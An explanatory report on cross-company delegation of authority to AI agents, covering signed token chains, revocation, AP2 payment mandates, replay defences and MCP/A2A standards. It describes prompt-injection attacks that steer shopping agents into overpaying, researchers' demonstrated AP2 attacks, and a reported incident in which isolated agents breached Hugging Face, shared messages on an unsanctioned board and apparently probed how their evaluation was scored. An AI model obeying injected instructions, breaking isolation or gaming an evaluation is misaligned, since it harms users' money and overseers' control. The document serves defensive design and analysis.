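Suppose the airline has a secret root key *K* and issues a macaroon for Mara's customer account. Mara's phone and then her assistant each add a condition:

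*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "Mara's account")

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "Lisbon–Oslo, at most €600, before 16:00")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most €550, before 15:45")

Each tag is the key for computing the next. At every handover, the sender passes on all of the text but only the newest tag. The broker's agent therefore receives the account name, both conditions and *t*₂. It can add another condition by computing *t*₃ from *t*₂. To remove the €550 limit, it would need *t*₁, which it can't recover from *t*₂.

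The airline starts from *K*, recomputes the three tags in order and compares the last one with the tag it received. If they match, it applies the intersection rule and checks that the request meets every condition. A holder therefore gains nothing by adding "at most €700".

Only a holder of the root key *K* can verify a macaroon, because the calculation has to start from *K*. The airline can't safely give *K* to other verifiers, because anyone who has it can also forge macaroons by computing *t*₀, which is a valid macaroon with no conditions.

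This works well for a company that issues tokens for its own services, but less well for Mara's booking, because the broker is supposed to compare airlines and a macaroon from one airline doesn't work at another. She would need one from each airline before the search began. The broker's agent also can't confirm that a macaroon is genuine before it starts work.

A plain macaroon is a bearer token, so the broker's agent could hand it to a second broker and the airline wouldn't notice. To enforce Mara's limit of one handover, the assistant has to add a condition requiring the presenter to prove it holds a particular key. Birgisson and colleagues also allowed conditions that only a third party can satisfy, such as a fresh statement from an identity service that Mara is logged in.

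### Chains that anyone can verify

Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret. Biscuit, an open token format, uses them as follows.

1. An issuer, say Mara's identity service, generates a temporary key pair. It signs a block that contains her terms and the temporary public key, and gives the assistant the signed block and the temporary private key.
2. The assistant generates another temporary pair. It writes a block with the €550 limit and the new public key, and signs it with the private key it received.
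3. It passes on both blocks and the new private key but keeps the old one back, so the broker's agent can add a block but can't replace the assistant's.
4. The airline verifies Mara's block with the issuer's public key, and the assistant's block with the temporary public key in Mara's. It then checks the request against the conditions in both.

Verifying the token requires no secret, so any airline can do it, and so can the broker's agent before it starts the job. The assistant can also seal the token by adding a final signature with the last private key and then discarding the key, after which nobody can add blocks. A sealed token can still be copied, so Biscuit also needs proof of possession to stop a second broker from using a copy.

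Verifiable credentials, which the web standards body W3C defines, are signed statements about a person, organisation or device. Mara could issue one about her assistant's key, and the assistant could issue another about the key of the broker's agent. The airline would then have the same two-grant chain as in the checklist. South suggests verifiable credentials when the companies share no identity provider. The W3C standard specifies how to express and sign each statement, but the parties still have to agree what "price ceiling" means and how to compare the ceilings in two credentials.

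| Mechanism | Who can narrow authority | Who can verify it | What keeps a later step from widening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | An authorisation server | Services that trust that server | The server's policy |
| ID-JAG | The identity provider, then the receiving company's server | The receiving company's server | The policies of both |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Holders of the root key | Every added condition applies |
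| Biscuit | Any holder, until someone seals it | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Every added condition applies |
| Chained verifiable credentials | Each agent that issues the next credential | Anyone with the principal's public key | The relying party's own comparison |

For Mara's booking, Biscuit or a chain of credentials looks like the best fit on paper, because the airline can make every comparison itself. But the airline has to see the figures to compare them, so it learns that Mara would have paid €600. An authorisation server could have checked that figure and issued a token containing only the €550.

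### Why several companies are harder than one

South's example of a largely solved case is an employee whose assistant queries the company's customer database, updates a project and searches an internal knowledge base. The employee, the assistant and all three tools are registered with one identity provider. If the assistant asks for a narrower token, the tools can trust that the provider's server has narrowed it, because the same administrator controls the server and the tools. The permission "read customer records" means the same thing throughout the system, and the server is always reachable if someone needs to withdraw access.

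These advantages disappear when an agent has to work across companies. South describes a financial adviser's agent that collects a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three, so the agent has to prove to the investment platform that the user gave it authority at the bank. Workload identities such as SPIFFE's don't help much because they depend on control over the machines an agent runs on, and the other company doesn't have that control and can't inspect it.

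A single hop between two companies is still manageable because they can share a login provider, as in the ID-JAG flow, or make an agreement. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) places a gateway at each company's edge. The calling agent gives the gateway a token and a description of its task. The gateway exchanges the token for one limited to the destination company, and both the gateway and the receiving service check for revocation. The draft requires credentials to distinguish the agent from its principal, and recommends that they represent the full chain of delegation when an agent acts on delegated authority. The draft, which expired in September 2026, sets requirements for an architecture but does not specify a complete protocol.

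With a second handover, the last company has to judge a decision made by a company it may never have dealt with. The airline knows the broker, but under Token Exchange it depends on some server having correctly read a grant from Mara's assistant, and a mistake at any server carries over to all the later ones. According to Reece, Token Exchange gives an arbitrary relying party no way to verify that each step narrowed the authority or that the principal stayed the same. An intermediary could replace Mara with Jonas, another of the broker's customers, and the airline might charge the wrong person.

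Reece sets out ten requirements for a solution but deliberately doesn't propose one. The airline should be able to verify attenuation from the chain itself and confirm that the requester holds the right key, without an earlier agreement made for this interaction or a live call to Mara's side. It should also check Mara's own entitlements separately from the agent's authority, since an agent that may change bookings in general should not change another customer's. Other requirements cover revocation, audit records that fit together across companies, and compatibility with existing protocols.

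Reece distinguishes obtaining an unknown company's public key from establishing that the key belongs to that company. The first is a technical problem that shared infrastructure can solve, but the second requires an initial act of trust that no protocol can remove. An airline does not have to repeat that act for each booking, because the company can use its old key to sign a statement that identifies its new one.

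The most demanding requirement applies to purchases that a human must approve at the last moment. If Mara's grant requires such approval, later agents may tighten that condition but must not be able to drop it. Her approval has to cover the exact action, including its arguments, and it must work only once. Reece adds that a refused request must not use up the approval. Otherwise a faulty or hostile agent could submit slightly wrong requests, such as the right flight with the wrong bag, and force Mara to approve again and again.

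Two teams told Reece that their software could tie an approval to an exact action but did not yet carry the approval condition along the delegation chain. Reece suspects that current token formats cannot express that condition. The teams were describing their own software, and two reports are too few to show that the formats are the cause.

Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company locally verify a narrowed delegation chain that began elsewhere and also supports revocation and audit across companies. He is a consultant with his own implementation, so he has some interest in the gap, but South, writing with about twenty co-authors and many reviewers, had reached much the same view ten months earlier. The claim is about deployment, since Biscuit already has the cryptography for offline attenuation. Companies still lack a format they all accept, shared definitions of its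 terms, and a quick way to learn that someone has withdrawn a grant.

Even a perfect chain covers only the authority passed through it. If the broker's agent also has Mara's airline password, it can buy a €900 ticket without presenting a grant. Reece therefore assumes that the agent has no other way to take the same action, and leaves the companies to ensure this.

### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose Mara's trip is cancelled and she withdraws her permission at 14:40. The simplest way to revoke it is to issue only short-lived tokens and stop renewing them. How well this works depends on all the lifetimes involved.

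The example lifetimes in the ID-JAG draft show the problem. Say that Mara's assistant deals with the airline directly and obtained an ID-JAG at 14:39, one minute before she withdrew. Her identity provider now refuses to issue another, but the existing one is good until 14:44. At 14:43 the assistant presents it to the airline's authorisation server, which has heard nothing, and receives an access token that lasts 24 hours. The withdrawn permission works until 14:43 the next day. In the worst case, the delay is the sum of the two lifetimes:

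300 s + 86,400 s = 86,700 s, or 24 hours and 5 minutes.

The short life of the ID-JAG does little to limit access if the access token obtained with it lasts a day. With 60-second access tokens, the assistant could keep presenting the ID-JAG until 14:44, and its last token would expire by 14:45. The server would have to issue more tokens, but the assistant would lose access within five minutes of Mara changing her mind.

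Another method is a status list. The issuer assigns every credential a position in a long list of bits and sets that bit to 1 when somebody withdraws the credential. The issuer signs and publishes the list at intervals. A list for a million credentials is 125 kilobytes before compression, so a relying party can easily download it and check credentials locally. If the issuer publishes every 5 minutes and the airline keeps its copy for up to 15, a withdrawn grant can work for up to 20 minutes. That happens when Mara withdraws the grant just after one list appears and the airline downloads that list just before the next one appears.

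The airline can also check the grant with the issuer during each purchase. This cuts the delay to seconds, but it slows down every purchase and lets the issuer see where Mara's agent is shopping. It also makes the airline's sales depend on another company's server.

| Arrangement | A grant withdrawn at 14:40 may work until |
|---|---|
| 24-hour access token, issued at 14:43 | 14:43 the next day |
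| Access token that expires with Mara's grant | 16:00 |
| Status list, with the intervals above | 15:00 |
| 60-second access tokens | 14:45 |
| Live check at each purchase | A few seconds after 14:40 |

Reece wants timely revocation without live calls, but acknowledges that the two goals conflict. His compromise is to set a maximum age for revocation information, based on what is at stake, and refuse requests when the information is older. An airline might accept an hour-old list for a fare search but require one less than a minute old for a purchase. If the issuer's server then fails, the airline has to turn away valid purchases because it can't rule out a recent revocation.

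When Mara withdraws her grant, the grant that her assistant gave the broker's agent must also end. This is called cascading withdrawal. In a signed chain, a grant is valid only while every grant before it is valid. If the airline receives the whole chain and checks the status of each grant, the broker's grant fails as soon as the airline learns that Mara has withdrawn hers, even if she doesn't know that the broker exists.

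Token Exchange has no such rule. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The standard allows a server to pass on a revocation but does not require it, so delays can add up along the chain. Suppose tokens last an hour, as in another of their examples, and each server checks only that the incoming token has not expired. The assistant received its token at 14:39. At 15:38 the broker's agent exchanges it for a new one, which works until 16:38, almost two hours after Mara withdrew her permission and 38 minutes after her original deadline. For *n* tokens with lifetimes *L*₁ to *Lₙ*, the delay can approach *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *Lₙ*.

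The attenuation rule for expiry times prevents this. Under it, no token may outlast the one it came from, so the broker's token has to expire by 15:39, however late the exchange happens. Servers that exchange tokens for agents should enforce this rule even when they can't enforce the others, since comparing two times requires no agreement about what a scope means.

South calls revocation in offline chains a critical and largely unsolved problem. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework offers a partial remedy by letting services notify one another of security events in near real time. Mara's identity provider could use it to tell the airline about her withdrawal at 14:40, if the airline had subscribed. South also recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If Mara's grant allows one purchase, her agent can buy at most one ticket before a slow withdrawal takes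 effect, as long as every airline that accepts the grant checks the same count.

If an attacker takes over the broker's agent, Mara can protect herself by withdrawing her grant, but the agent can still use the grants it holds from Jonas and everyone else. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, in which the operator permanently deletes the agent's identity, cancels all its credentials and tells its partners to remove it from their access lists. The brokerage has to do this itself, because Mara can withdraw only the authority she gave.

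## Why a valid credential does not settle whether an action is authorised

Suppose the airline's agent has made every check in the previous section and found nothing wrong. It is natural to infer that the credential is valid, so the sale may go ahead. The inference depends on four further assumptions:

- Mara's grant covers this exact purchase;
- nobody has already used the grant up;
- the agent is doing what Mara wants;
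- everything the agent does passes through a point where somebody checks credentials.

Any of them can be false while every signature verifies.

### Whether the grant covers this action

A user sets a goal, and their agents choose the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends the result to a client. The assistant can process the records itself or use a hosted service, which discloses them to another company. Reading the records, using the service, sharing the draft and delivering the report each need separate permission, and permission for one step does not cover the next.

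Similarly, the broker's agent may need Mara's passport number for the airline's booking form. If it also sends the number to a service that checks visa rules, it has given her data to a company she never approved, even if it buys the ticket she wanted. A successful purchase is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

The contents of a transaction can also change after somebody approves it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, gives examples that don't involve AI. In one, a company wires money to a bank account whose details were changed after a manager approved the invoice. In another, two managers approve a payment on screen, but the file their bank receives has different details. The managers' approvals are genuine in both cases, but they don't cover the payment that was actually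 sent.

### How AP2 ties consent to a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem by tying the buyer's signed approval to the contents of the order. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification released in April 2026, calls these approvals "mandates". If Mara's assistant bought directly from the airline and she approved the final order herself, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

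1. The airline writes out the order (the seat, the bag and the €525 total) and signs it.
2. The assistant computes a hash of the signed order and puts it in two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the airline. The Payment Mandate, which also contains the amount and the payee, is for the credential provider, the company that supplies Mara's payment details.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app on her phone, displays the contents, obtains her approval and has both mandates signed. It must not use a language model.
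4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The airline receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, and compares the hash in the mandate with the hash of its own order.
6. The airline's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same order and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain *h* = Hash(*O*), where *O* is the signed order. If the airline raised the total to €575, the order would have a different hash, and neither mandate would match it. The credential provider learns the amount and the payee but receives only *h* in place of the full order. AP2 requires the airline to use a signature scheme that includes a random element, to stop the provider from hashing likely orders until one matches.

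Mara has left her assistant to work alone for two hours, so she can't approve the final order. AP2 handles this case with open mandates, which she signs in advance. These contain the assistant's public key and constraints such as a list of permitted merchants and a maximum amount. When the assistant finds a suitable order, it writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. The airline and the credential provider each receive the relevant open and closed mandates and check that the order meets the constraints. They must treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed.

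The broker doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The broker could instead act as the merchant and resell the airline's seat, but then Mara's mandate would name the broker, and the airline might not appear in the signed record.

### Two brokers and one budget

Now suppose that, to save time, Mara's assistant authorises two brokers to spend up to €600 each. One broker's agent buys a €590 seat from one airline while the other's buys a €580 seat from another. Each chain has a single handover and a ceiling no higher than Mara's, so both airlines accept. Mara owes €1,170 for two seats, and could have owed up to €1,200.

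Attenuation, the rule that a grant can't be wider than the one it came from, doesn't prevent this because it applies to each grant separately, and the excess comes from adding up two grants with the same origin. The limit on handovers doesn't help either, because it restricts the length of each chain, not the number of chains. With *k* brokers, the total could reach *k* × €600.

The assistant could divide the money and give each broker €300. This is safe and needs no coordination, but neither broker could then buy a €480 seat. If either broker may spend the full amount, somebody has to keep a running total, and even that can fail if two requests arrive at the same time.

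| Moment | Separate check and deduction | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A asks for €590 | System reads a balance of €600 | System checks the balance and sets €590 aside in one step |
| Broker B asks for €580 | System still reads €600 | System finds €10 and refuses |
| Payments complete | Both, for €1,170 | Only A's, for €590 |

The system that Blackburn and colleagues describe reserves the money for every payment, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card before the final bill. The reservation is atomic, meaning that no other request can interrupt it. Before reserving the money, the system computes a hash of the exact transaction and checks the transaction against the payer's authority and policies. It then issues a short-lived credential that works only for that transaction and only with a particular key. The payment system uses up the credential as it commits the payment,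 so nobody can present it again.

They list ten conditions that must all hold at that moment. A valid, unused credential is only one of them. The others include a matching hash, reserved funds, recent revocation information and any approvals the organisation requires. A separate session credential lets an agent look up information and propose payments, but payment systems must not accept it as authority to pay.

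The paper describes the design of a product that its authors' company sells, so it isn't independent evidence that the product works. The argument for reservation doesn't depend on the product, though. A relying party can't enforce a shared limit by inspecting a delegation chain, however well constructed, because the chain contains no record of what other agents have spent.

Mara's card issuer or credential provider is the natural choice to keep the total, since both purchases would draw on the same account. This has the same privacy and reliability drawbacks as a live revocation check. Also, if a broker's agent crashes after reserving €590, that money is unavailable until the reservation expires.

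AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a budget constraint for repeated purchases, which the verifier has to check by adding up earlier payments. For a single purchase, AP2 relies more on the buyer's shopping agent, which must not use an open mandate for another order until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the documentation doesn't require them to.

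This seems backwards. The documentation itself describes a shopping agent that an attacker has manipulated into approving several orders. It relies on ordinary code around the model to restrain the agent, and requires the agent's maker to protect the receipts from the model. But the credential provider has no guarantee that a particular company built this code properly, and it could protect itself by rejecting the second mandate.

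### Replay

Replay is the repeated use of a valid authorisation that was meant to work once. It can happen by accident. If the airline's confirmation gets lost, the broker's agent may assume the purchase failed and send the same mandate again. Mandates can also end up in engineers' debugging logs, where anyone with access can copy them.

The usual defence against reuse of a mandate is a nonce, a number that appears in only one mandate. The verifier looks up each mandate's nonce in a register, refuses the mandate if the nonce is there, and adds the nonce if it isn't. The look-up and the addition have to form one atomic step, or two copies arriving at the same time could both be accepted.

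A nonce doesn't stop a thief from using a mandate before its owner does, perhaps with another merchant. The mandate therefore also needs context binding, which means that it works only for a particular task, agent, merchant and type of action. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, do this with

*H* = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

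where ‖ joins pieces of text and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The verifier computes *H* from the request in front of it and compares the result with the value in the signed mandate.

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, tested both defences in a simulation. They wrote a verifier in Python, placed it in front of a mock merchant and sent it many requests at once. Some requests repeated a mandate in its original context, and others moved it to a different context or redirected it. They also built a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times, which in their view reflected AP2 as written.

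| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same mandate, same context | Mandate moved or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Context binding | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Single use | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

The full verifier stopped all of the attacks, while the baseline stopped none. In the test of leaked mandates, it rejected no legitimate requests out of 5,000 requests in total. The complete check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, mostly to verify signatures.

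A verifier can always recognise a repeated mandate if it keeps a correct record of used ones, and never can if it keeps no record. The 0% and 100% results therefore only confirm that the software worked as designed. They don't measure how often such attacks succeed against real shops. The more useful findings are that each defence stops attacks that the other misses, and that running both adds little overhead.

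Lan and colleagues report that the register levelled off at about 12 megabytes, and conclude that its size depends on peak activity and not on the total number of transactions. But their test lasted only 10 seconds. At 10,000 requests a second, it could produce at most 100,000 nonces, so the register had to stop growing when the test ended. Twelve megabytes for 100,000 nonces is about 120 bytes each. A verifier has to remember a nonce while the mandate remains valid. For mandates that last two hours, like Mara's, the same traffic would produce 72 million nonces and fill about 8.6 gigabytes, which one server can still hold but is around 700 times the reported figure.

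The baseline is also out of date. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate* that Lan and colleagues studied the first version of AP2, and that version 0.2 added defences against replay. A merchant that checked only the signature and expiry time would now violate the specification, which also requires it to compare the order's hash.

### Genuine authority, wrong purpose

Even if the grant covers the purchase, the money is available and nobody has used the mandate before, the agent that signs the order may still be acting on somebody else's instructions.

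Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The compiler was a confused deputy because it used authority it held for one purpose to carry out a request from someone who lacked that authority.

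Hardy's remedy was to attach each permission to the request it is for. A user who wanted the compiler to write to a file would have to pass it their own permission to write to that file, and this user had none for the billing file. Delegation chains apply the same idea. If the broker's agent has to attach Mara's grant to Mara's purchase and Jonas's grant to Jonas's, neither customer can get it to spend the other's money just by asking.

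Prompt injection is harder to prevent. An attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a product description or a message from another agent, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The web page mentioned earlier, with hidden instructions to buy the most expensive fare, is an example. The broker's agent legitimately holds Mara's grant and is working on her request, so it attaches the right grant even when it follows those instructions. Making it prove that it holds the right key doesn't help, because it does. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection at present, and tells implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

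Aviv and colleagues examined what such an attacker could do under the second version of AP2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

In one demonstration, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its product terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. The sub-agent that should question this difference lets the claim through, because an earlier software change weakened its instructions. The user then sees and approves a request for a $50 camera with an $80 limit, described as headroom for the checkout. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Nobody forges anything, and the payment is within the signed limit.

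The user approved the $80 because the merchant had supplied a false reason and the agent had raised no warning. One could still argue that the user authorised it, since the approval screen showed the figure. The signature proves that the user consented to the figure, but it does not show why.

Another demonstration is closer to Hardy's compiler, with the credential provider as the deputy. A merchant on a shared payment platform obtains details of a competitor's live transactions, then gets the credential provider to perform operations reserved for other parties. This works because the provider checks which connection a caller uses but not the caller's role. The resulting records name only the platform.

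The camera attack needs three weaknesses at once, and it fails if any of them is missing. The demonstrations prove that such attacks are possible in a system the researchers built, which is weaker than evidence of how often they would succeed elsewhere. Nor are the risk ratings success rates. Aviv and colleagues average a conventional severity score with a score for features typical of agents, such as autonomy and the use of tools, then multiply by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. For manipulated text that reaches the agent before signing, this gives

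(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2 out of 10.

Mandate replay has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but scores only 6.3 in the simplest deployment because it has fewer agent-like features. A shop that used this ranking to decide what to fix first might neglect an ordinary attack that does more damage.

### What a fixed policy can decide

A common reply is that the model should only search, compare and propose, while ordinary code that it cannot change should decide whether the action goes ahead. If the code contains the rule "at most €600, Lisbon to Oslo", it will reject a €700 payment even if hidden text on a web page has led the model to propose one.

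The reply is correct but incomplete. Blackburn and colleagues draw the same line, keeping account credentials and the final power to pay out of the model's reach. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen's code reject any ceiling above the user's limit, which would have stopped the camera attack. Merchants could still report a price or fee, but nothing they wrote could justify a higher limit.

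Zhou and Zhang extend this distinction to information that an agent finds, which may inform a decision without granting authority. A retrieved document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply the recipient's correct address, but neither can approve sending the report to anyone else. Among the systems they survey, Progent evaluates conditions on each tool call and requires approval before the policy expands, and ToolFence checks where sensitive values in a call came from.

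Such a policy limits the damage, but it doesn't ensure that a purchase serves Mara's purpose. Suppose hidden text persuades the agent to buy a €599 seat when an equivalent one costs €480. The purchase satisfies every rule, and Mara loses €119. Or suppose she is travelling to a wedding at noon, and the agent buys a €300 ticket for a journey that ends at two. The policy allows this too, because it specifies a route and a price but doesn't mention the wedding.

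Mara could add the arrival time, but AP2's standard constraints cover things such as merchants, items, amounts and payment dates. "Arrives before noon" would need a new type of constraint, and an airline that didn't recognise it would have to treat it as failed. Mara may also not think of everything that matters to her until she sees the options. As she adds conditions, she gets closer to choosing the flight herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate.

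In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandates that Mara approves. Aviv and colleagues list as a threat an agent that fills in missing constraints on its own and produces a mandate that is too broad. A check against "the user's limit" works only if the code receives that limit by a route the model can't alter, such as a separate field where Mara types €600. If a model translates her sentence into a policy, the code will enforce a mistranslation as strictly as a correct translation.

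Asking Mara to approve every purchase would catch some of these errors, though the camera buyer also gave approval. Blackburn and colleagues argue that confirming everything would make delegation meaningless. They reserve human approval for departures such as a new payee, a higher amount or an irreversible payment. The €599 seat and the two o'clock arrival might well involve none of these. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining and using a valid mandate, and leave the problem open.

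### Actions that never meet a check

A check can stop only the requests that pass through it. Lan and colleagues therefore route every request through their verifier and forbid agents from contacting merchants directly. This applies the security principle of complete mediation, which requires software to check every operation on a protected resource. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is difficult with agents because one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the original call may not cover all of those effects. Some of the systems they survey therefore intercept a browser's web requests or confine the programs that run an agent's tools.

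The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, mentioned in the opening section, is a large example of agents acting outside their intended limits. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted its own investigation and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. METR judged that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their cybersecurity evaluation was scored.

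Better authority checks could have made part of this harder. Proof of possession and short lifetimes limit what agents can do with credentials they find and share. If Hugging Face had required a chain of grants from an account holder to the requesting agent, the agents could not have presented one, because no account holder had authorised them.

These measures, and even a perfect format for delegation, do nothing against an intruder that exploits a flaw in the software, because the intruder never presents a credential that the authorisation system could reject. Defending against such an intruder depends on older methods: repairing the flaw, restricting which networks and machines an agent can reach, and watching for unusual behaviour.

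The message board gave the agents another way to bypass the rules of delegation. Attenuation limits the authority that one agent passes to another in a signed grant. An agent that posts a working password or describes a weakness passes on the means to act without a grant, so there are no permission limits to compare and no delegations to count. Only the isolation between the agents could have prevented that exchange, and it had failed.

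## What interoperability requires and what current standards cover

The airline can check a permission from a company it has never dealt with only if the two already agree on format, meaning and trust. Agreement on format lets the airline's software read the credential's fields and find its signature and the key that verifies it. Agreement on meaning ensures that both companies take "may book travel" to permit the same purchases. Agreement on trust means that the airline accepts the party that issued the credential. Two companies can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

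### A readable credential that still fails

Suppose Mara's identity service issues her permission in this simplified form:

```
{
  "issuer": "identity.example",
  "principal": "Mara",
  "action": "book-travel",
  "route": "LIS-OSL",
  "max_price": 600,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "16:00",
  "handovers": 1
}
```

The airline's software reads every field and verifies the signature, but it also has to interpret the terms. If it applies "max_price" only to the fare, it sells a €570 seat, adds the €45 bag and charges Mara €615. If it uses Oslo time, which is an hour ahead of Lisbon, it stops accepting the permission at three o'clock Lisbon time, an hour before Mara's deadline. It is also unclear whether "book-travel" includes a hotel and whether "LIS-OSL" includes the flight home.

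Suppose the airline interprets every term as Mara intended but has never heard of identity.example. Anyone can register a web address, generate a key and sign a statement about Mara, so the airline has good reason to refuse.

Misread terms are probably the most dangerous of these failures because nobody notices them in time. An unknown format produces an error and an unknown issuer produces a refusal, but an airline that misreads the ceiling completes the sale, and Mara finds out from her card statement. AP2's rule about unrecognised constraints helps only when the verifier detects that it can't interpret a constraint.

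### Ten adapters or 45 bridges

Companies could handle these differences by building a bridge to translate between each pair of systems. This takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bridges for *n* systems, so ten systems need 45. If all ten agree on a common profile, each needs only one adapter between its own system and the profile. Adding an eleventh system would take ten more bridges, but only one more adapter. For the 40 assistant makers and 500 travel companies in the opening section, 540 adapters would replace 20,000 separate arrangements, although each company would still have to decide whom to trust.

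A profile is a document that chooses among the options in broader standards and specifies what they leave open. Without one, two companies can both follow OAuth and still fail to connect, because each may choose its own permission names and token type.

The one advantage of a bridge between two systems is that it can preserve every detail both support, whereas an adapter loses whatever the profile can't express. If the profile has no field for handovers, Mara's limit of one handover is lost before it reaches the airline, even if both ends could have enforced it. An adapter should refuse to translate a permission when it would have to drop a restriction, because dropping one would give Mara's agent authority she never granted. Dropping part of what she allowed only makes the agent less useful.

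A profile for her booking would have to settle at least six matters:

- discovery, or how her assistant finds the broker's agent, its keys and the kind of credential it accepts;
- identity, including whether a name refers to a product, a running copy or a company;
- delegation, so that each party can compare the grant it receives with the one before;
- a vocabulary of permissions;
- revocation, including where to look and how old the answer may be;
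- records, so that the logs of all three companies refer to the same request in the same way.

### Finding an agent and giving it a task

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that began at Google, deals mainly with discovery and task management. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it lets independent agents work together without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. If Mara's assistant and the broker both used it, the exchange would go roughly as follows.

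1. The brokerage publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent's identity, skills, web address and authentication requirements. It may sign the card.
2. The assistant fetches the card, verifies any signature and reads which security schemes the broker's agent accepts, for example OAuth.
3. The assistant obtains a suitable credential by that scheme. A2A doesn't issue credentials itself.
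4. It sends a message asking for a Lisbon–Oslo ticket. The broker's agent replies at once with a task, which has a unique ID, and carries on searching.
5. If the broker's agent discovers that it needs further authorisation, it can signal this during the task and wait.
6. It delivers the ticket and marks the task as completed, after which the task accepts no more messages.

A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it and links it to the publisher's key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a gap analysis of agent-identity standards, points out that the contents are still the operator's own claims. A dishonest operator can sign and publish a card that contains false claims.

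The card also describes what an agent can do, but not what it is authorized to do. "Flight booking" on the broker's card means that its agent can book flights, but Mara's permission has to come from somewhere else. Otsuka and colleagues find no standard mapping between agents' capabilities and OAuth scopes, so each company has to decide whether a token marked "travel" covers a skill called "flight booking".

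A2A doesn't revoke authority either. If Mara cancels her trip at 14:40, her assistant can ask the broker's agent to cancel the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee success, because the task may already have finished or the agent may not support cancellation. Even if the request succeeded, a credential that the broker's agent holds would stay valid.

The task ID gives the assistant and the broker a common reference for a later dispute, but it is much less than an audit record. The broker's server can return less of the message history than a client requests, and it shows each client only the tasks that client is allowed to see. The airline wasn't a party to the task, so it has no right to look up what Mara's assistant originally asked for.

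### Getting a token for a tool

The airline could also offer its booking system as a set of tools, such as "search fares" and "buy ticket", through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional, so a server can support MCP without checking its callers. Servers that support authorisation over the web should follow the specification, but those that exchange text directly with another program on the same computer should not.

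If a server supports authorisation, it takes the role of the photo site in the OAuth example, and a separate authorisation server issues the tokens. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells identity software, describes these tokens as short-lived and bound to a single MCP server, so a token for one airline's server would not work on another's.

Many of the July revision's authorisation changes concern clients that deal with many authorisation servers at once. An attacker who runs one of those servers may try to mislead a client about which server sent a response. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a client must now check the issuer's name whenever an authorisation response includes it. If an honest server leaves its name out, the client can't make the check. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing credentials at a different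 authorisation server, and requires them to register again if a tool's authorisation server changes.

Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* lists six authorisation changes and says none contains a new security idea. Descope sells software in this field and has an interest in presenting upgrades as easy, but its list supports this judgement, since the changes turn existing good practice into rules.

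The revision also changes what a client's identity refers to. In the older method, the authorisation server gave each new client an identifier. The revision favours using a web address as the identifier, and the server can fetch a description of the client from that address. As with Web Bot Auth, this identifies whoever controls the address, but not the running copy or Mara.

The revision also removes sessions, which let a server remember a client between requests. Descope warns that this moves a security risk into code that few developers will think to examine. The airline's server might now give an agent a shopping-cart number that the agent must send back with its next request. The specification forbids treating that number as proof of identity, but if the server does so anyway, someone who guesses or steals the number could take over the cart.

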